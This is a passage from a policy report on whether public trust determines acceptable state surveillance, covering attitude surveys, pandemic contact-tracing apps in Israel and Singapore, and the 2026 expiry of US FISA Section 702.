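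Degli Esposti and colleagues cite a 2013 Eurostat survey in which people rated their trust in several institutions from 0 to 10. In all nine countries in their study, people trusted the police more than the legal system, and the legal system more than the political system. In Spain the police scored 5.4, the legal system 3.1 and the political system 1.9. In Denmark the scores were 7.9, 7.5 and 5.9. If people trusted a monitor mainly because they had confidence in the courts and legislators who constrain it, Spaniards should have trusted their police much less than they did.

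### Facial recognition in four countries

For *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed 6,633 people online in August and September 2019 and analysed the answers of the 6,099 who had heard of facial recognition. In China 67% accepted the technology in general, compared with 50% in the United Kingdom, 48% in the United States and 38% in Germany. The respondents were recruited through more than 100 apps and mobile websites, so at best they represented internet users rather than the whole population.

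Acceptance of government use differs less between the countries. It was 51% in China, 42% in the United Kingdom, 38% in Germany and 37% in the United States. Much of China's lead therefore seems to come from the uses people choose for themselves, such as unlocking a phone.

Kostka and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept facial recognition if they thought it reliable or useful for security, and less likely if they expected it to violate privacy or increase discrimination. In the three Western countries, the odds of acceptance were two to three times as high among people who thought it improved security as among those who did not. The study's statistical model did not include trust. Other research in the same four countries found that people who trusted government institutions were generally more accepting, but that worries about privacy had the biggest influence on attitudes.

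Familiarity may also matter. *Public perceptions about the police's use of facial recognition technologies* (2025) identifies it, along with privacy considerations, as critical to explaining people's hopes and fears about police use. Education does not predict acceptance consistently. Kostka and colleagues cite a telephone survey of 2,176 Germans in which less educated people were more accepting of surveillance policies, but in their own German sample, more educated people were more accepting of facial recognition.

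### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

In YouGov's *What Americans think about privacy* (2025), 42% of Americans said they would sacrifice personal privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism, up from 35% in March 2017. The question assumes this benefit, so it doesn't measure how many people think surveillance makes them safer.

Americans do not have much confidence in the agencies that would receive the information. In a February 2026 poll of 1,551 adults by The Economist/YouGov (2026), 22% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the CIA and 37% had very little. Trust also varies considerably between agencies. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a poll of 1,063 adults from the same month, 57% considered the National Park Service trustworthy, but only 33% said the same of the Drug Enforcement Administration, which kept its access to AT&T's telephone records secret.

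Over the past year, the US federal government has increasingly demanded that states hand over residents' personal data. Route Fifty's *Data privacy emerges as a 'core American value,' expert says* (2026) reports on a survey that the Center for Democracy and Technology released in April, in which 74% of Americans were worried about the information the government has on them and how it stores it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study in which less than a quarter of respondents trusted the government's use of facial recognition.

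In 2004, 77% were confident that law enforcement would use its powers properly, but the questions asked since then are too different to show that trust has collapsed. Comparable figures are also scarce in Europe. Klauser and colleagues note that some of the last large surveys on acceptance of state surveillance are more than ten years old, and they know of no research on acceptance of wiretapping or of the EU's proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material.

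### Does trust come first?

A correlation between trust and acceptance could arise in several ways. People may accept an agency's cameras because they trust the agency, or they may lose trust in it because they dislike the cameras. A third factor, such as political ideology, may instead affect both.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the third possibility could be. Suppose a country has 500 conservatives and 500 liberals. Of the conservatives, 80% trust the government and 80% accept monitoring. Of the liberals, 20% trust it and 20% accept monitoring. Within each group, people who trust the government are no more likely to accept monitoring than people who don't. In the country as a whole, though, 68% of those who trust the government accept monitoring, compared with 32% of those who don't. A pollster who ignored ideology could mistake this 36-point gap for an effect of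 trust.

American opinion on surveillance divides along party lines. Fox News' *Homeland Security and Wiretapping* (2006), a telephone poll of 900 registered voters, found that 85% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats supported renewing the Patriot Act in January 2006, when George W. Bush was president. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 74% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats approved of Donald Trump's handling of government surveillance. Republicans may like strong security measures more than Democrats do, or they may trust a Republican president with powers they would deny a Democrat. These two polls can't show which explanation is right because both presidents were Republicans. If attitudes reverse when the other party takes the presidency, trust in whoever holds power probably explains much of the divide.

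Even within one questionnaire, it can be hard to tell whether distrust of security agencies leads people to dislike a technology or the reverse. At the citizen summits, participants said whether a technology made them uncomfortable or might violate their rights before they said whether "security agencies which use" that technology were trustworthy. Someone who had just decided that deep packet inspection was sinister might well rate the agencies that used it as less trustworthy for that reason.

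Trust may also affect acceptance indirectly. Kostka and colleagues cite research from six European countries showing that people who trusted political institutions tended to think surveillance technologies made them safer. If trust changes what people believe about the benefits, a study that compares only people with the same beliefs about effectiveness will underestimate the influence of trust.

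Researchers can learn more by interviewing the same people several times. Davis and Silver did this in *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs*, using a national panel in three waves between 2001 and 2004. If people who lose trust in one wave become less willing to give up liberties in the next, this supports the view that trust affects what they accept. But an event between the waves, such as a scandal, could still have caused both changes.

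Experiments are better still, because chance decides who reads what. The four-country experiment provides some evidence on two of the possible explanations:

- **Trustworthiness affects acceptance.** People who read that specialists had found the data insecure became less supportive, and the random assignment means that the information caused the difference. It concerned the monitor's ability to keep data safe, one part of trustworthiness.
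- **Hearing about monitoring does not immediately lower trust.** Neither the scope of the proposed laws nor the warning about data security had a systematic effect on trust in the government. Reading about terrorist attacks raised trust slightly, but the effect was statistically significant only in Germany.

People changed their minds about the system but not about the government. The experiment didn't vary trust in government, so it can't show what effect that trust has.

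Reading one paragraph about a proposed law is also different from living under it. In 2010 the police in Birmingham, England, installed 200 cameras, mainly in Muslim areas. They told the public the cameras were for general safety, but the money came from a counter-terrorism programme. Degli Esposti and colleagues say the project damaged relations with the community. The police never switched the cameras on and had to remove them, at a cost of £300,000. Here monitoring clearly did reduce trust, although the deception and the choice of neighbourhoods probably did more harm than cameras alone would have.

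Trust and acceptance probably influence each other, and party loyalty probably affects both. The evidence that trust has some effect on acceptance is fairly good, since the pattern appears in several countries and with different measures, and the result on data security is experimental. The evidence that trust is the main cause is much weaker. Information about threats and targets had effects at least as large as information about data security, and many people supported monitoring by a government they didn't trust.

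### Answers given under authoritarian rule

Chinese citizens may report high acceptance of facial recognition because they are satisfied, badly informed or cautious about what they tell strangers. A respondent who suspects that the authorities can see her answers has good reason to say she approves, especially if she takes the survey through an app on her own phone.

Some results suggest that people were not just repeating the official line. Only 17% of Kostka and colleagues' Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition managed by private companies, compared with 60% for the central government. Acceptance was also lower for government use than for private use, the opposite of what one would expect if everyone were trying to please the government. Kostka and colleagues also cite another study of 6,100 Chinese citizens, in which 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% would have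 preferred the option of traditional identification. But complaining about companies or asking for another form of identification is much safer than opposing the state.

Some people who opposed facial recognition may also have given a neutral answer. In China 9% of respondents said they opposed it and 25% were neutral. On the extreme assumption that every neutral respondent was opposed, opposition would be 34%, slightly more than the 31% of Germans who said they opposed it. Most Chinese respondents would still be in favour. But this calculation doesn't account for people who said they accepted the technology when they did not.

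A list experiment can help with this problem. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I accept facial recognition by the government". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell which respondents agree with it, so respondents have less reason to lie.

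Even honest answers depend on what people have been able to learn, as Norris's findings on closed societies suggest. A citizen who has only read that cameras catch corrupt officials may sincerely approve of them without knowing that the same technology tracks Uighurs, a Muslim minority, in Xinjiang. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* criticizes earlier research for focusing on the surprisingly high public support for such technologies and ignoring the small but significant group who clearly disapprove. Under authoritarian rule, people in this group risk the most by answering honestly.

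Past experience of a surveillance state doesn't seem to have a simple effect either. In Kostka and colleagues' German sample, acceptance was 40% in the former East Germany and 37% in the West. With only 172 eastern respondents, a three-point difference means little, and many of them were too young to remember the Stasi.

High approval of surveillance under authoritarian rule is better evidence of what people are willing to say than of what they think. It is no evidence that they have consented in the sense the social contract requires. A person who can't find out what the monitor does, criticize it or vote against the government that runs it has not agreed to its terms just by telling a pollster that she accepts them.

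### What people accept and what is acceptable

People accept more monitoring from agencies they trust. However strong the correlation, this descriptive finding doesn't prove the moral claim that an agency's trustworthiness sets the limit on acceptable monitoring. Even if researchers had found that trust made no difference and that people accepted whatever monitoring their neighbours accepted, an agency likely to abuse its powers would still be more dangerous than one that wasn't, and citizens would still have good reason to allow it less monitoring.

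The descriptive finding would support the moral claim more strongly if people usually trusted the monitors that deserved it, but some evidence suggests they don't. In 2004, 77% of Americans were confident in law enforcement. They may have had reasons for their confidence, but they could hardly have known how the FBI was obtaining telephone records, because the audit that exposed its improper requests came out only in 2007.

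People also misjudge the danger that monitoring is meant to reduce. Klauser and colleagues note that fear of crime has increased sharply in Germany, although police statistics suggest that recorded crime has fallen. They think the growing fear may have made people more willing to accept surveillance.

People are entitled to decide how much of their own privacy to give up, even if they decide badly. A poll on surveillance, however, measures support for letting the state monitor everyone, including those who answered no. If 60% of Britons support a new surveillance law, the other 40% have not consented to it.

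Majorities sometimes accept measures that would make those who monitor them harder to control. In Davis and Silver's survey, 60% of Americans said schoolteachers should not have the right to criticize the government's anti-terrorism policies in class. Citizens need that kind of criticism to find out whether the policies work and whether officials are abusing them. Majority support for this restriction would not make the government more trustworthy, and the restriction might make it less so.

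People may also reject a well-designed system because an earlier government lied to them, or because they misunderstand how it works. Their refusal doesn't show that the system is unacceptable, though it may still be a good reason not to introduce it. Klauser and colleagues warn that regulation can fail if the public resists it.

Surveys can still help set the limit on surveillance. *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition* (Kugler, 2023) uses three empirical studies of American attitudes to inform the legal debate. Such studies are a good way to learn how much a loss of privacy bothers people and which safeguards they care about. But asking the public whether an agency abuses its secret powers is a poor substitute for inspecting the agency. If public acceptance set the limit, an agency could gain the right to read more messages by advertising successfully, without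 changing how it treats the people it monitors.

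## What did the pandemic show about consent to being tracked?

Covid-19 came closer than most events to a fair test of trading privacy for collective security. The danger threatened nearly everyone, governments offered to trace people's contacts in response, and many asked citizens to take part voluntarily. Researchers could also count how many people installed a tracing app, which is better evidence than what people say they would do. In *How Mass surveillance Crowds Out Installations of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications*, Toch and Ayalon (2023) cite a survey in five countries in which 75% of respondents said they would definitely install one. They estimate that between 15% and 40% of people did so in countries that introduced an app.

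### Two ways to trace a contact

When someone tests positive, contact tracers try to reach the people she may have infected before they infect others. She can name the friends she has seen but not the strangers on her bus. A tracing app uses Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which other phones have been nearby, including strangers' phones. The main designs differ in what happens after a positive test.

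Singapore's app, TraceTogether, relied on a central authority. *TraceTogether Programme* (Balakrishnan, 2020), a reply to parliament by the minister in charge, explains that each phone kept an encrypted list of the users it had been close to and deleted entries after 25 days. If the owner tested positive, the list went to the health ministry. Officials could link it to people's phone and identity numbers, find the contacts and order them into quarantine.

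Google and Apple designed a system that keeps the list of contacts on the phone. Draper (2025), in *Digital Contact Tracing*, describes roughly these steps:

1. Each phone creates a new key every day and uses it to generate codes, which it broadcasts to nearby phones. The code changes every 15 to 20 minutes, so a stranger can't use it to follow the phone.
2. The phone stores the codes it receives from others, along with its own keys from the past 14 days.
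3. If the owner tests positive, her phone uploads those keys to a server.
4. Other phones regularly download the keys, work out which codes they would have produced and look for those codes among the ones they have received.
5. If a phone finds a match and the exposure was significant, it warns its owner.

In the Google-Apple design, the server never learns whom the infected person met. Users have to trust two companies whose software few people can check. Officials also have to trust the public, because they don't know whom the app has warned or whether those people stay at home. Users of the central design have to trust the health ministry and the laws that decide who else can demand its data.

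With either design, the app records a meeting only if both people are using it. If users are spread evenly through the population, the share of meetings it records is the square of the share of people who use it.

| Share of people using the app | Share of meetings recorded |
|---|---|
| 15% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 92% | 85% |

Each refusal therefore leaves other people less protected, as it did among the hundred citizens. According to an early estimate, an app would succeed only if 60% of the population used it, though later work cited by Toch and Ayalon found that it could prevent some infections at any level of use. Macnish and Henschke ask what a democracy should do if too few people volunteer. It could abandon the app, keep tracking a few public-spirited users to little effect, or stop asking for consent.

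### Israel's two systems

Israel started with compulsory tracking. On March 16, 2020, the government let the General Security Service, the domestic security agency, trace contacts with a phone-tracking system that it normally used against terrorists and only with a court order. The system, known as the Tool, followed the location of every mobile phone in the country. When someone tested positive, it identified people who had been nearby, and the health authorities texted them to tell them to quarantine. The text didn't give the place or exact time of the contact.

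Six days later the health ministry released a voluntary app called HaMagen, "the Shield". The first version stored a phone's location history on the phone and compared it there with a list of places infected people had visited. It could therefore warn a user even if the infected person had never installed the app.

Toch and Ayalon surveyed 519 Israelis online from May 4 to 7, while both systems were running. The sample was close to the population in age, gender and religion. Of the respondents, 166 had the app, 45 had deleted it and 308 had never installed it. Toch and Ayalon then estimated how each belief, including concern about privacy and trust in the health authorities, was related to having the app when the others stayed the same.

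The more useful people thought the Tool was, the less likely they were to have the app. Each one-point rise on a five-point scale of perceived usefulness went with 45% lower odds of having it, equivalent to a drop from a 50% chance to about 35%. Among people who had installed the app, the same one-point rise went with 8.57 times the odds of deleting it, but so few people had deleted it that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 26.

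Toch and Ayalon call this crowding out, meaning that a compulsory measure makes people less willing to do something similar voluntarily. They suggest several reasons why it might happen:

- **Signalled distrust.** Tracking everyone may tell citizens that the government doesn't trust them to volunteer, and they may respond by being less cooperative.
- **Lost autonomy.** People often dislike being controlled, and the Tool left them no decision about whether to tell the authorities about a contact.
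- **Less need to take part.** An app takes effort to set up and drains the battery, which seems pointless if another system already does the job.

The Tool also spared people an awkward choice between reporting a contact, which would probably mean quarantine, and ignoring it.

The survey didn't test these explanations, but its results fit the third one best. The people avoiding the app were those who thought the Tool worked. If resentment had been the main cause, they should have been those who disliked the Tool. Worry about battery life was also the second-strongest predictor of deleting the app.

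The study can't show how many people would have installed HaMagen if the Tool had never existed, because everyone in the sample was subject to it. The app's weak uptake may also have simpler explanations. Reichman University's *The Technological Tracking Strategy during Covid-19* says that the ministry never promoted the app adequately, that it sent erroneous alerts and that people struggled to tell it apart from the Tool. Toch and Ayalon's figures suggest such confusion. About 43% of respondents worried about privacy with the app and 42% with the Tool, although the app kept location data on users' phones and the Tool gave it to a security agency.

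The Tool was also imprecise. Israel's State Comptroller found that between 3.5% and 4.7% of the people the Tool sent into quarantine had caught the virus, compared with 24% of those identified by human investigators. The Tool therefore confined between 21 and 29 people for each infected person it found, while the investigators confined about four. Much of the burden fell on people who posed no danger. However, these percentages don't measure how many infections each method caught, and the Tool may have found strangers whom no patient could have named.

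In the survey, 53% of respondents did not trust the government to delete the data after the crisis, and 21% did. But Israel's courts and parliament restrained the Tool. The government suspended it in June 2020 after petitions to the high court. Parliament then allowed it again by statute, but only while there were more than 200 new confirmed cases, and its use for contact tracing ended in March 2021. Zar and Elkin-Koren observe in *The By-Design Approach Revisited* that neither the high hopes for the app nor the grave fears about the Tool came true.

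### Singapore's promise

Singapore at first made its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, voluntary, partly for technical reasons. In a speech on June 5, 2020, Balakrishnan said the app was not compulsory "at this point in time" because it didn't work well on iPhones. He also promised that the data was "only used for contact tracing". By then, people had downloaded the app 1.5 million times.

In September the government began handing out small tokens that did the same job as the app, and in October it announced that people would need the app or a token to enter places such as malls and hospitals. The Vibes' *Singapore admits police can access contact tracing data* reports that privacy worries slowed take-up at first, but it rose to almost 80% of residents after the government's assurances and this announcement.

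On January 4, 2021, an MP asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the government that the police could obtain any data for a criminal investigation under the Criminal Procedure Code. According to CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, this power also covered data from the national venue check-in system and from a tracing device made for migrant workers. The police had apparently used TraceTogether data once, in a murder case.

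In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) told parliament the next day that he "had not thought of" the code when he made his promise. He may well have been telling the truth. But the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition party, pointed out that several ministers had given blanket assurances since at least mid-2020, and asked why nobody in the government had corrected them.

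Within days the government admitted its error and announced a new law, which it introduced on February 1. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) let officials use the data only for contact tracing and for investigating seven categories of serious offence. These included murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape, but also drug offences punishable by death. People could refuse to hand over data if the order broke these rules. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The government had to delete the data once the systems were no longer needed against Covid-19.

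The law gave people less protection than the minister had promised in June 2020 but more than they actually had then, when the police could demand the data for any criminal investigation. It also covered data that the systems had already collected, so people who had joined because of the original promise could either accept the new terms or leave.

### What the enrolment figures mean

Very few people left TraceTogether after the disclosure. Mothership (2021) reports that in the following month 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined. *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports that by April 30 about 4.92 million people were enrolled, or 92% of the population over the age of six. By then 1,155 had asked to leave, about one for every 4,300 participants.

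Balakrishnan concluded that Singaporeans knew he had misspoken but trusted both the system and the police. The Singapore Government's *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023), however, acknowledges that the error "affected public trust" and says that TraceTogether's link to venue check-ins ensured people used it. Someone who expected to need the app to visit a hospital had a good reason to keep it even if she no longer believed the minister.

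Enrolment also overstates cooperation. Some people reportedly kept the app but switched off Bluetooth, which made it useless for tracing, and anyone could leave a token in a drawer. People who did either would not appear among the 1,155. The figures show that breaking the promise didn't cause large numbers of people to leave the programme, but this doesn't mean people forgave it, since they now had more to lose by leaving.

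Singapore kept the second half of its bargain. Its Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) said that the police had used no contact-tracing data in investigations between February and August 2021. In *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced early that year that the government had dismantled both systems and deleted the data, except for records from a murder case in May 2020. The police will keep those indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

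The deletion made TraceTogether's contribution harder to assess. In May 2026 an MP asked how many cases it had identified that ordinary tracing would have missed. Singapore's Ministry of Health replied in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026) that it no longer had detailed data. It estimated that officials had issued about 600,000 quarantine orders, with TraceTogether supplementing conventional methods, and put the programme's total cost at about S$180 million. According to the White Paper, TraceTogether and the check-in system together helped cut the time needed to find and quarantine close contacts from four days to less than one and a half, but nobody can now say how much of this was due to TraceTogether.

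Officials could have kept this evidence and still protected privacy. The 2021 law allowed them to turn the records into anonymous statistics and required them to delete only data that identified people. If, before deleting the records, they had counted the cases that only TraceTogether had found, citizens could have judged whether the bargain had been worth it.

### Does it help to explain the system?

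Israelis worried almost as much about an app that protected their privacy as they did about the Tool. In an undergraduate research paper at Oberlin College, Draper tested whether a clear explanation helps people tell such systems apart, using a June 2022 survey of 101 American adults. He also tested whether it mattered who released the app.

He divided the participants into four groups. Two groups read how a tracing app protects users' privacy, while the other two read only a vague statement that it existed. Within each pair, one group was told that Google and Apple had released the app and the other that the US government had. All participants then said whether they would trust the app.

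| What participants read | Number of people | Would trust the app |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 46 | 35% |
| No explanation | 55 | 33% |
| Released by Google and Apple | 51 | 35% |
| Released by the US government | 50 | 32% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.919 for the explanation and 0.905 for the organization, so chance alone would very often produce differences at least this large. About half of all participants were unsure whether they would trust the app.

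Draper thinks a larger sample would probably not have changed the result, but a high p-value in a small study is weak evidence of no effect. With about 50 people in each group, the true difference between the two organizations could plausibly range from 15 percentage points in the government's favour to 22 in the companies' favour. The sample was also not representative, since 87 of the 101 participants were white and only 16 were Republicans.

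Many participants may also not have understood the explanation. Only 10 of the 46 people who read it scored above 80% on questions about it, although 39 said they possibly or definitely understood how the app protected their privacy. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about the effect of giving people an explanation than about whether they would trust a system they understood. The misunderstanding is still a problem for consent, because people who wrongly think they understand a system have little reason to ask more questions before agreeing to it.

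Some 46% of participants said they would download the app voluntarily, and 66% said they would if their local government required it. Draper concludes that a requirement may increase downloads but is unlikely to increase trust, which is consistent with what happened in Singapore. However, his participants were only imagining a requirement, and a third of them still didn't say they would comply.

### Asking, compelling and promising

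Compulsion can get people to use a tracking system, but it makes it harder to learn whether they agree with it. In June 2020, use of Singapore's app was close to a genuine measure of consent, because the app was voluntary and people believed that only contact tracers would see the data. That was no longer true once Singapore tied the app to entering public places. The Israeli study suggests that a compulsory system may also weaken a voluntary one. If the compulsory system is also less accurate, the public could end up with less protection and less privacy.

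A government could reasonably conclude that a dangerous enough epidemic justified requiring people to use a tracking app. If only 40% of people use one, it misses 84% of meetings between people, and the people missed may include those at greatest risk. But the government would have to defend the requirement by its benefits and safeguards, not by the number of people enrolled.

People who joined TraceTogether before January 2021 had agreed to contact tracing by the health ministry, not to help the police. Using their data to solve a murder breaks the promise made to them. It is a mild case of function creep and may be justified, but their consent doesn't justify it.

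The episode also shows that a minister's sincere promise is not enough if the law doesn't guarantee it, because the police could legally have broken Balakrishnan's. Australia dealt with this problem earlier. Its voluntary app, COVIDSafe, had interim legal protections from its release, and parliament passed a permanent law on May 14, 2020, according to Australia's Attorney-General's Department. The law made it an offence to misuse the app's data or to require anyone to take part (Federal Register of Legislation, 2020). A shopping mall that turned away people without the app could therefore have been breaking the law.

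Enrolment in TraceTogether kept rising after the Singapore government's mistake, but people may remember what happened to its promise and be less willing to volunteer in another emergency. Figures on TraceTogether can't measure that later effect.

### Why a pandemic is an imperfect guide

In the Israeli survey, 35% of respondents sympathized with people who left their phones at home to escape tracking. When harmless people do this, contact tracing becomes somewhat less effective, but a terrorist who does it may completely defeat a system meant to track him. Monitoring aimed at attackers therefore has to be much harder to avoid, which makes it much more intrusive. It may also have to be more secretive because, as Macnish and Henschke point out, human enemies, unlike a virus, respond to rumour and intelligence. A health ministry can therefore publish how its app works without helping the disease.

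The benefits of pandemic tracking are also easier to see. Someone whose app warns her of an infection benefits personally, because she can get tested and protect her family. A system that looks for bomb-makers gives a harmless person no such warning. Officials can also compare tracing methods by counting how many of the people they quarantine turn out to be infected, as the Israeli comptroller did. Attacks that could kill millions are so rare that a monitor might run for decades without producing a comparable figure.

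Tom Sorell, writing in Macnish and Henschke's collection, argues that tracking people in a pandemic is morally very different from bulk data collection against terrorism. He thinks pandemic tracking can save many more lives and has a stronger scientific basis, as long as it is combined with accurate, timely and widely available tests. If he is right, people who accepted a tracing app had better reasons than they would have for accepting Bostrom's freedom tag, and we can infer little from their acceptance about whether they would wear the tag.

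It is less clear how people would respond to a much deadlier disease. Fear of terrorism often makes people more willing to accept surveillance, but the evidence from Covid-19 is mixed. Draper cites research in France, Australia and the United States in which people were less willing to use tracing apps when concern about Covid-19 was high. He also cites a study in which people who knew someone who had died of Covid-19 were over five times as likely to be willing to install an app with privacy risks.

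A pandemic also ends, or at least becomes ordinary. Israel could tie its tracking to the number of new cases, and Singapore could shut its system down when the risk of a severe outbreak was low. There is no similar daily count for the danger that someone might one day build a weapon in secret, and a year without an attack doesn't show that the danger has passed. A government that promised to delete its records once that danger was over might therefore never have to delete them.

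## What happened when US legislators stopped trusting the monitor?

In June 2026, Congress let a major US surveillance law expire. Democrats refused to extend it largely because they did not trust Bill Pulte, a housing official President Donald Trump had picked to oversee the intelligence agencies. The House of Representatives had voted by a wide margin in April to keep the law's powers going, and those powers had not changed since.

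### How Section 702 works

The law was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. The rest of FISA generally requires officials to show a special court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 requires no separate order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes a yearly cycle:

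1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, write procedures for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collect.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures for up to a year or orders changes.
3. The agencies choose foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and tell American phone and internet companies to hand over their communications.

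The court therefore approves the rules but not the individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 349,823 targets in 2025, and Newsmax's *Trump Urges Extending Foreign Surveillance Program Despite Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports almost 292,000 in 2024.

The agencies may not target Americans, but they collect Americans' messages to people who are targets. If a Chicago importer emails a supplier in Turkey who is a target, both sides of the exchange go into the database. An FBI agent can later search the database for the importer's email address and read her messages without a warrant. Most of the argument in Congress is about these searches.

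In *FISA*, Grayer (2026) reports that officials call the programme critical to stopping terrorist attacks, fentanyl smuggling and ransomware. The government also says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, though that figure doesn't show how often analysts could have managed without the material. Many critics still accept that the programme is valuable. Brad Knott, a Republican congressman, called it "undeniably useful" against foreign attacks while warning in the same statement that it could violate Americans' rights.

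### Abuse and repair

Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They looked up Black Lives Matter protesters, suspects in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. In one case they searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

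Congress renewed the law in April 2024 with new restrictions. An FBI supervisor or lawyer now had to approve most searches for an American beforehand, as CQ-Roll Call (2025) reports, and agents had to justify them in writing. The number of recorded searches had already started to fall:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

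The FBI had tightened its own procedures in 2023, so the new law can't account for the whole decline. The law also expanded the government's power in one respect. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that it let officials demand help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations.

The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of searches for Americans in the year to April 2025 followed the rules. Most of the rest involved mistakes such as typos, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). At that rate, about 100 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would be improper, a large improvement. But the inspector general would not say that the problems were "entirely in the past". The FBI's auditing office was short of staff, and the bureau was folding it into another division.

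A federal privacy watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, found a similar compliance rate of 98.5%. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the board also worried that the new rules might make agents reluctant to run proper searches. If so, some of the decline in searches may have weakened security.

A falling total can also hide a change in whom the FBI searches for. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, a senator said that the FBI made more than three times as many "sensitive" searches in 2025 as in 2024, a category that includes searches for politicians and journalists. The senator didn't know whom the FBI had looked up, and the public doesn't know either.

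### The search filters

The compliance figures cover only searches that officials recorded. Suppose an agent looks up everything that an arms dealer has sent or received. Because the dealer is a foreigner, the search doesn't need the approval that a search for an American does. The agent can then use a filter to list the people who wrote to him, pick an American, and read her messages to him, although nobody approved a search for her and the database has no record of one.

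The FBI had a similar tool called the "participants filter". Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED investigation, says the Justice Department told the court in February 2025 that agents had used it for searches they hadn't properly counted. The FBI switched it off the next month, then restored it with changes.

On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court ruled on the wider use of such filters. The ruling is secret, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes what journalists have learned about it. The court reportedly held that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person, and ordered the government to rebuild the filters. It still approved another year of collection. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed.

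Eight days after the ruling, the government published a fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), which put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9%. WIRED found that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's objections, which could change that rate considerably. Nobody outside the government knows how many unapproved searches agents made through filters. If, hypothetically, they made 1,000 on top of the 7,413 searches they recorded, applying the inspector general's compliance figure to the recorded searches would give a true rate of about 87%.

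### How the law expired

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20. Republican privacy advocates helped defeat a five-year extension and an 18-month one, and Congress then passed only short extensions.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 17 | Extend the law to April 30 | Passed |
| April 29 | Extend it to April 2029 with new safeguards | Passed the House, 235 to 191 |
| April 30 | Extend it again, to June 12 | Passed the House, 261 to 111, and became law |
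| June 5 | Take up the House's bill of April 29 | Failed in the Senate, 47 to 52 |
| June 11 | Extend the law briefly without changes | Failed in the House, 198 to 218 |

The bill of April 29 required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and made deliberate violations a crime. But it did not require warrants, and it banned the central bank from issuing a digital currency. That ban made the bill "dead on arrival" in the Senate, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

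During the April debate, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has opposed the programme for years, said Congress should not renew it while the March ruling was still secret. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate intelligence committee agreed to ask for the ruling's release within 15 days. The administration didn't release it. In a letter on June 3, Wyden (2026) told senators that the ruling described "serious abuses" and invited them to read a classified account.

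By then Tulsi Gabbard had resigned as director of national intelligence, and Trump had chosen Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, to replace her temporarily. This upset a bipartisan plan to renew the law. Seven Republicans also voted no on June 5, according to Knox's (2026) *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up*.

Six days later the House rejected a short extension. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, said Trump had to reverse his choice of Pulte before they would negotiate in good faith. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee and normally a strong supporter of the programme, described giving it to Pulte as "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that seven Democrats voted for the extension and 19 Republicans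 against it. The law expired at the end of the next day, a week before Pulte was due to start the job.

### Why collection continues

The lapse had little immediate effect. Under the law's transition rules, any order or directive already in force remains valid until it expires. The court gave its yearly approval in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027, nine months after the law lapsed. Companies must still hand over data, and the rules protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

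Himes warned in June that nobody had tested this theory in court. But the Congressional Research Service points to a close precedent from 2008, when the surveillance court held that it could enforce directives issued under an earlier law that had expired. In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the communications collected. But he worried that companies might stop cooperating if Congress waited much longer.

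After March, officials would generally need probable cause and a separate court order for each target, which would be impractical for 350,000 people. Goitein argues that the government can avoid this deadline by applying for a new approval, because the old one then continues until the court decides. Senator John Cornyn and Adam Klein, who runs a national-security research centre, think waiting would be risky. In June two senior Republican senators suggested preparing an executive order to fill any gap.

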